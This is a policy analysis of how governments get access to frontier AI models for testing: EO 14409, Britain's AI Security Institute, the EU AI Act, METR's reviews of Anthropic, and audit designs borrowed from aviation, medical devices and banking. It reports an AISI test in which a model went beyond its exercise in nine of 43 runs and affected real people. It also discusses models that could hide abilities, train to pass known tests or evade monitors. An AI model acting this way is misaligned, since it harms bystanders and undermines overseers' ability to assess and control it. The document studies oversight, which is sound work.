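In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cyber abilities, which made it useful to defenders but dangerous in the hands of hackers. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, on access, deals only with cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

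The section gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of cyber ability and a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
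3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 30 January, three months before the public's. The order does not state whether the government's access ends when the banks receive the model.

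It also does not define "access", which could mean sending questions through an API or holding a copy of the weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also warns that federal systems holding this sensitive information could attract attackers.

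The order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against dishonest insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. It leaves the details to the agencies. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thought the government had mishandled its model could not sue under it.

The limit on use could matter a good deal, because some of the agencies that examine a model may also want to use it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

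Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause was a late addition. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, Trump withdrew an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. That draft was also voluntary, but it allowed 90 days for review instead of 30. Another Just Security analysis argues that to impose a licence lawfully, the president would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

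The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, raises a different objection, that the NSA should not both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside would catch a mistake. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. The FAA also decides how its standards apply to each aircraft, but applicants can buy DO-178C and read what Level A requires, while AI developers cannot look up the NSA's threshold.

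### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time and talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the government did not release the document, the measures it would use in the tests or a starting date, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

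The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had been able to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

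Several senators have written to the administration for details, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy has criticized the framework. Hale (2026) reported in September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that federal agencies also face a lawsuit.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation. The case for keeping the rest secret is weaker. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

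### The dispute over licensing

Critics argue that the voluntary framework is a licensing system in practice. The fullest version of this argument is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but its case rests mostly on a short sequence of events:

- On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to them.
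- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said it had limited the launch at the government's request.
- On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but described its decision as the best way to reach wider release.

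The administration can reply that it has broken no promise. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and the export controls rest on a different legal power. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

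The critics are right that a developer now has good reason to fear the consequences of refusing evaluation. But companies in licensed industries usually get published standards in return, and no public document sets out what an AI developer must do to pass. Export controls mainly restrict who a company may supply with its technology. They can give a developer a strong motive to cooperate with evaluators, but they do not define what the evaluators may examine.

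### The centre's independence

The Commerce Department's centre has lost two directors since April. The first was new that month and lost the job within days, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

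The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, which makes it hard to judge what its access achieves. Forty evaluations might have uncovered serious faults that developers then fixed, or very little. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited the same two men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

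Some critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think proximity to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to detect any interference. Trump has asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact announced in September. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

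### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. It too relies on developers' consent, and the leading American companies have let it test models before release. A test that went wrong in the summer of 2026 shows unusually clearly what that access involves.

The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic places on its general-release models, and the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. On 4 August, the institute published a report. It no longer leaves internet access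 on by default in such tests.

The institute could therefore run the model many times, without the model's usual protections and in an environment the institute chose. It also publicly disclosed an embarrassing failure. It is unclear from the episode whether the institute held the weights. Anthropic later analysed the transcripts of all nine runs, so it also learned in detail what the institute had asked the model to do.

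Access that depends on developers' consent is fragile. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems first.

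Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. Britain had more money for testing than the American centre and a good working relationship with Anthropic, but it had no legal power to require access.

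### The EU AI Act

The European Union can compel access to models under its AI Act of 2024, which applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documents about each model, including how they trained and tested it, and to produce them when the AI Office asks. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a crude measure of danger, but developers can work out whether their models exceed it.

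Article 91 lets the Commission demand those documents, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could establish what information exists and what would be useful.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

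Article 92 does not mention weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them, but a developer could dispute that. Without the weights, a model's source code would reveal less about the model than an insulin pump's source code reveals about the pump.

Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess the risk, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article allows some exceptions, such as for legal proceedings.

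Article 78 has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, Articles 91 and 92 and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that withholds documents or access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. After four months, it is too early to tell how officials will use these powers or how hard developers will resist.

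The Commission's power also depends on where a company sells its models. It probably could not demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. If a developer sold a model in Europe and the American government asked it to keep the model from foreign evaluators, the developer might have to either accept a European fine or displease the American government.

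The seven questions from the start produce very different answers for the four arrangements:

| Question | US testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The developer's agreement | A voluntary framework | The developer's consent | Articles 91 and 92 |
| Evidence | Models, often with fewer safeguards; no published right to documents | "Access" to covered models, undefined | Models, at least once without cyber safeguards | Documents, API access and source code; weights uncertain |
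| Place | Classified settings allowed; other details unpublished | Unpublished | Agreed with the developer | API or other technical means |
| Readers | The centre's staff and experts from other agencies | The NSA and other agencies | The institute's staff | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| Copies | Unpublished | Unpublished | Agreed with the developer | Officials must delete data they no longer need |
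| Secrecy rules | Any special terms are unpublished | Kinds of protection named, details unpublished | Agreed with the developer | Article 78 |
| Refusal | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, but a fear of export controls | No penalty | Fines, and possibly restriction or withdrawal |

### Bills in Congress

At least one American bill would go further on model weights than the European law does. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and, on request, supply materials that could include code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. This would resemble the FDA's premarket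 review, except that the FDA does not routinely ask for code.

Other proposals would require testing or reporting, which would not by itself let the government see inside a model. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing. Tech Policy Press says the draft also includes independent audits, and that the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress regards the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the government's power to restrict models.

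### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of a frontier developer comes from METR, a private non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic removes some passages before publishing these reports, but METR has read unpublished versions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument in eight claims about misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. The report also describes how the company monitors models that its staff use.

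In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

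Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can now learn that those examples exist, but cannot judge whether the reviewers interpreted them correctly.

The reviewers worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could criticise Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not check it against the monitoring records, much as a bank examiner may read a validation report without examining the model itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

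An earlier case shows why underlying records are worth checking. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey about whether a model could automate research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

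Anthropic later gave METR much more access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a more worrying finding than Anthropic's own.

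Readers could check little of the evidence behind METR's related assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

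Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies with supervisors stationed in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, has social ties to Anthropic's employees and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. The lack of independent authority is the most serious of these problems. When JPMorgan stopped sending the OCC its daily profit and loss reports, the OCC had statutory authority to demand them. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could tell the public but could not force the company to restore it.

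## Which access rules could carry over to AI models

The FAA, the FDA and the bank supervisors can each require companies to show them records, but the American centre that tests AI models has no such power. The table compares the three regimes with the centre's testing.

| Question | Aviation | Medical devices | Banking | US AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Any inspection needed to determine compliance, and approval before use | Clearance or approval before sale for many devices, and factory inspections | Examination of all a bank's affairs, and of some work its suppliers do | The developer's agreement |
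| Evidence | A few summary documents; design data, code and test records on request | A file on risks, requirements and tests; normally no source code | The bank's documents about its models; vendors may withhold code, data or method | Running models, often with fewer safeguards; no published right to documents |
| Place | The FAA's offices, or the site of the company or its supplier | The FDA's offices, and the factory during an inspection | Mainly the bank | Classified settings allowed; other details unpublished |
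| Reader | FAA engineers and designees, many of whom work for the manufacturer | FDA reviewers and inspectors | Examiners, who rely on the bank's own checks | The centre's staff and experts from other agencies |
| Refusal | No certificate | No permission to sell, and possible prosecution | Orders, fines and possible prosecution | No stated penalty |

The centre gets the running model but has no published right to the kind of long file that an FDA reviewer gets about a device's software. The FDA reviewer does not get a running copy of that software.

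The most useful warnings about the 737 MAX and JPMorgan's risk model were in internal documents, so an AI evaluator who has only the finished model could miss a similar warning.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

Evaluators cannot read a model's weights the way an engineer reads an insulin pump's code. Reading the developer's source code is not enough either, because it mostly describes the training process, and the model's behaviour also depends on what it learned from the data.

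*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process, such as one used for loan approvals or visa lotteries, is fair. Disclosure is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and an outsider cannot tell whether the disclosed program made a particular decision. It may be unnecessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a secret program without revealing it.

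Kroll and colleagues describe a tool called a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A developer could publish a short code calculated from a model's weights on the day of a government test. If the developer later swapped the weights, the code would no longer match. Aviation inspectors already use a simpler check to confirm that the software on an aircraft is the approved version.

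A commitment can prove that the model is the same one, but not that it is safe. Proving that a program behaves correctly requires a precise definition of correct behaviour. DO-178C also depends on such a definition, because reviewers trace each detailed requirement to code and tests. A developer can require that its model never help anyone build a weapon, but it cannot break that requirement into hundreds of smaller ones and identify the weights that implement each.

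Models also change much faster than aircraft. The developer may give a model a new tool, relax a filter or send some questions to a different model without changing the weights that evaluators tested, so the evaluators' conclusions could be out of date within weeks.

### What testing alone can show

Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 independent tasks on a simulated computer network, and it never tries to break out. If it really tried in 0.1 per cent of such tasks, the chance of seeing no attempt would be:

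0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The evaluators can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none of them fail.

A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be far too high. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could try to break out 1,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluators would need three million trials without a failure. Boeing's target for a false MCAS activation in some manoeuvres was one in ten million flight hours. Showing by testing alone that the software met this target would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,000 years with a single aircraft. This is one reason the FAA also examines how a company designed its software.

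The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluators wrote only 100 tasks and reworded each 30 times, the model might respond the same way to all 30 versions. They would then have closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit would rise to about 3 per cent.

The result also doesn't apply to conditions unlike those in the test. A model might behave differently with a real internet connection, or if it recognised the exercise as a test. Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose requests at random. They may try thousands of phrasings until one gets past the safeguards, then use it repeatedly.

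Testing is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found a model going beyond its exercise in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of showing the problem at least once.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for giving evaluators more than black-box access. It distinguishes three main kinds of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

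Black-box tests can mislead for several reasons. An evaluator can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. The evaluator may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that the developer could remove. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault.

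Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. A black-box evaluator can only try many conversations and compare the answers, while a white-box evaluator can also check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal signals at all. If not, the model probably cannot tailor its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

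*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box tests and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such tests work on any kind of model, show how the actual system responds and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

The two positions are compatible. A tester who breaks into a network with a model's help has shown the danger and hardly needs the weights. A developer's claim that its model would never help with a break-in is much broader, and the evaluator needs other evidence to check it.

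### How much assurance different access gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, each giving auditors more access than the one below. In these audits, outside experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Usual length | Main access | Cost | What it could miss |
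|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
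| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant records | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody had anticipated |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They did not think the top two levels were feasible in January 2026. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit if demand for audits grew, although this does not make the proposal wrong.

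The American centre's published terms look most like the first level, because nothing published entitles it to the logs, decision records and interviews that the second level includes. Money is also a constraint, since ten second-level audits at $1 million each would use up the centre's annual budget.

### A short submission, with everything else on request

An AI developer following the FAA's pattern would send the government three short documents. Early in development, it would send a plan describing the model, its expected dangers and the intended tests. Before release, it would send an index identifying the exact weights, instructions and filters, along with a summary of the test results, departures from the plan and known problems. It would keep everything else, including the training records and detailed test logs, and produce any of it when asked.

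This would suit a small agency that cannot read or store everything, and it would also improve the agency's tests. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the right settings for training a model further can take weeks or months, so an evaluator with the developer's settings could save a lot of time. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer has already run can also try different ones.

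The main weakness of these access rules in the 737 MAX case was that the FAA could have asked for almost any document, but nobody there knew which ones to request. An AI developer should therefore have to give evaluators a list of all its internal safety tests and reviews, with the date and a one-line result for each. The list might be a few pages long, and an evaluator who saw "monitoring test, failed" would know to ask about that test.

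The right to request records is also of little use if the developer never made any. DO-178C describes 22 kinds of data that an aircraft software project should produce, but there is no equally settled list for AI. Brundage and colleagues name more than 30 possible sources of information, from computing logs to board minutes, and their list would be a reasonable place to start. A government would still have to decide which of these every developer must create and how long developers must keep them.

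With these two additions, the rule would carry over well to AI models. It would give evaluators the kind of evidence they now seem to lack, and it would work even if no one could read a model's weights.

### Sampling at the developer's site

FAA engineers can visit a company, trace a few requirements through to the tests and question the staff. AI evaluators could similarly trace a safety claim through the developer's records, although they could not trace a requirement through a model's weights.

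If a developer claims to monitor its most capable model whenever its own staff use it, an evaluator could ask how the monitor works, choose 50 of those sessions at random and check whether the monitor examined them. If the monitor raised an alarm in one, the evaluator could ask an engineer what happened next. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report did not include this kind of check.

Evaluators could also repeat a random sample of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues include this in their second level, which they think could expose a developer that reported only favourable results. For deeper work, evaluators could run their own analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for on-site work. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

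A sample can mislead if the developer chooses what goes into it. A developer may have a well-guarded public model and an experimental one that its staff use with far fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved system. To avoid it, evaluators would need to draw their sample from a complete list of the developer's models, including unreleased ones.

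The developer's staff should be present when evaluators read records, because an engineer can quickly explain an odd log entry, but not when evaluators run secret tests, because an engineer who sees the tests may later train the next model to pass them. Tests run on the developer's computers may leave traces even when no staff are present, so the most sensitive tests should be run in a government facility.

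Sampling records would work less well for AI than for aviation, because an evaluator who finds 50 good records learns little about how the model will behave in new situations. Sampling is better suited to checking whether the developer does what it claims.

### Delegated reviewers

A government could authorise some of a developer's employees to check models on its behalf, as the FAA does with designees. These employees would know the models well and see problems early. The government would also need fewer experts of its own, which would help because AI companies pay much higher salaries than governments do.

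Boeing's experience is a strong argument against letting AI companies' own employees review models on the government's behalf. Some of Boeing's FAA designees recognised the dangers of MCAS, but their warnings did not reach the agency. AI companies also have a strong incentive to release models before their rivals do, and an employee who delayed a release might suffer for it. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that reviewers must be genuinely independent of the company.

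Scholars disagree about who should evaluate AI models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of oversight, including those for aircraft and medical software. Government bodies tended to do more of the checking themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify and a few companies dominated the market. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could check a developer's management and security and run standard black-box tests.

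Brundage and colleagues prefer a private auditing industry with public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. But they warn that overseers without their own expertise can become "rubber stamps".

The number of staff a government would need is very uncertain. Stein and colleagues counted about 1,800 full-time staff for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices. Scaling these numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, they estimated 600 to 900 staff on the aviation pattern and 100 to 200 on the medical device pattern. They describe the estimates as rough, and an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many models need checking. Their study compares how regimes divide the work but does not measure which ones prevent more accidents.

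The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using government-funded research centres, which would be a compromise for classified cyber tests because government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Involving them would take extra time, which could be a problem if the government has only 30 days with a model.

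Outside review could work if the developer neither chooses the reviewers nor controls their pay. The reviewers would also need to be able to report directly to the government, and the government would need enough experts to repeat some of their work. Giving a developer's own employees the power to approve its models would repeat the FAA's mistake in a field with less settled standards.

### Examination through the customer

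A defence ministry that buys an AI model could have the same role as a bank that buys a loan model. It would get access through its contract, and a separate government evaluator would review the ministry's findings.

Suppose the ministry wants a model to summarise intelligence reports. Its contract could require the developer to:

- supply its test results, known problems and a description of the training data
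- let the ministry test each new version before using it
- give notice before changing the model, its filters or its tools
- allow the ministry to share its findings with the government's AI evaluators

The last term is easy to forget, but without it the ministry might find a dangerous fault that the developer's contract barred it from reporting to another agency.

Governments need no new power over developers to write audit requirements into their purchases, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, especially for defence and health. A ministry also has a reason to look for faults in a model it relies on, because it may suffer the consequences itself. Some developers may already feel pressure from government customers. When President Trump signed the executive order on AI testing in June, TechTarget noted that it was unclear whether review would be voluntary in practice for companies seeking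 federal contracts.

A ministry's bargaining power depends on how many suppliers it can choose from. If only two companies can do the job and both refuse to share their test results, it may have to accept their terms or do without. Small banks have the same difficulty with large vendors. A government could help by publishing standard terms for all its departments to use.

A ministry may also want a powerful model so much that it tolerates faults, just as a bank may like a model that understates its risks. The separate evaluator would therefore need to examine the ministry's work critically and have the authority to report concerns outside the ministry.

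Customer examination would also miss many models. The ministry might receive a special version with different safeguards, so its findings might not apply to the public version. The ministry would also have no contractual right to inspect a model that the developer used only in its own research. Customer examination is therefore useful in addition to direct access, but cannot replace it.

### Reporting known hazards and material changes

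Since 2020, aircraft makers have had to tell the FAA about important changes without being asked. A similar duty for AI developers would cover hazards they discover and changes that make an earlier evaluation unreliable.

Under a reporting rule for AI models, a developer whose tests showed that a model could avoid its monitor would have to report this within a fixed time, even if it believed another safeguard would prevent any harm. Boeing had a similar test result for MCAS but judged the danger acceptable because of its assumptions about pilots. The rule would let someone outside the company question such reasoning.

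A material change is harder to define. A developer may adjust its products every day, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should lead to a new review. If developers reported every change, evaluators could miss an important one, just as JPMorgan's examiners overlooked the new risk model among the bank's routine reports.

The FDA's change control plans suggest an answer. Before release, the developer and the evaluators would agree on which changes the developer could make by itself and which tests the new version would have to pass. The developer would keep a record of these changes. It would have to report anything outside the plan, such as:

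- new training that raised the model's score on a dangerous task above an agreed limit
- access to the internet or another tool that evaluators had not tested
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard
- use of the model for a purpose that the plan did not cover

Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the audit's conclusion lapse automatically after a material change until someone had reviewed the change. If customers or governments relied on the audit, the developer would then have a reason to report changes promptly. But the agreed limits would need regular revision, because a plan written for one model might not cover what the next could do.

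The duty to report depends on the developer's honesty, and a developer might avoid running a test if it would have to report a bad result. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat some of the tests themselves and check the developer's reports against a sample of its records. Still, the 737 MAX and JPMorgan cases support this rule more clearly than any other, because in both the company knew about a change whose importance its regulator failed to recognize.

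### What consent can support

An American developer could already agree to most of these rules voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre's job includes making voluntary agreements with developers. Such agreements could cover document requests, site visits and reports of changes, but a developer could refuse, or withdraw when an evaluation became uncomfortable.

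Another government can also interfere with voluntary access. In September the Trump administration asked developers to hold back new models from Britain's institute, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. The British institute had little control over either decision.

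Even without a new law, evaluators can give companies some reason not to refuse requests for information. Brundage and colleagues borrow a practice from financial auditing, in which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason. An AI evaluator could publish a list of what it requested and received, and state which safety claims it could not check. This would work only if the evaluator published its conclusions, which the American centre has stopped doing.

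A legal duty to provide access would be more dependable, and it would not have to require government approval of every model. Bank supervisors have broad powers to examine banks but let banks use most models without permission. Congress could likewise give evaluators the right to inspect a developer's models and records, set penalties for refusal, and leave release decisions to the developer. The government could not automatically stop a dangerous release, but developers would no longer control how much it could learn about their models.

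## Which confidentiality safeguards could carry over to AI models

A rival that obtained a company's certification plan would learn how the company satisfies the FAA, but it would still have to design, build and certify its own aircraft. Someone who obtained an AI model's weights would have the product itself, including any dangerous abilities it has, and the developer could never be sure of recovering every copy.

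An evaluation involves other secrets too:

- The developer wants to keep its training methods from rivals, who could use them to catch up. These secrets lose value as the methods go out of date.
- The developer may want to keep safety findings from customers, the public and people who might sue. Findings about a fault that nobody has fixed can also help attackers.
- The evaluator wants to keep its test questions from the developer.

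The need to keep test questions secret has no close parallel in the older regimes. An aircraft maker usually knows which flight tests the FAA will require, and this does little harm. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for tamper-resistant AI hardware, warns that an AI developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities on those tests, or to behave safely only on them. Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

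American secrecy law does little to protect the government's test questions. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act cover information about companies, not the government's own tests. Officials can classify the most sensitive questions, but then they cannot send them through an ordinary API.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | What it protects best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
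| Reading on site without taking copies | Aviation and banking | Training methods | Few records for anyone to check later |
| A supplier's file that only the agency may read | Medical devices | Training methods, from the supplier's customers | Customers rely on evidence they cannot see |
| Criminal penalties | General federal law and medical devices | Training methods and safety findings | Officials may become too cautious to share a warning |
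| Binding terms for contractors | Medical devices and defence procurement | Whatever the contractor handles | Standard terms may forbid useful tests |
| Preserved legal privilege | Banking | Lawyers' advice about safety findings | Developers may label ordinary findings as legal advice |
| Notice before public release | General federal law and medical devices | Training methods and safety findings | Delay |
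| Limits on other uses of the evidence | EU law and defence procurement | Safety findings, and the model's abilities | Officials may have to ignore some wrongdoing |

### Reading on site and supplier files

Documents about training methods are well suited to review on the developer's premises, because the agency then never holds a second copy that someone could steal. Under *Forsham*, public records requests probably also do not cover documents that the agency leaves with the developer.

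The drawback of this safeguard is that only the developer has a copy of what the evaluators read. If a model caused serious harm a year after its evaluation, Congress would want to know whether the evaluators had read about a failed safety test. The evaluators should therefore keep a dated list of everything they read, and the developer should have to preserve those exact versions for several years. With these requirements, the safeguard carries over well.

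A system like the FDA's device master file would help when one company builds a product on another's model. The model's developer could describe its training data once, in a file only the government could read, and then authorise the agency to consult it when a hospital supplier or defence contractor needed approval for a product built on the model. The file should contain only documents, not model weights, because an agency that stored several developers' weights in one place would be an attractive target for thieves.

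### Penalties and contracts

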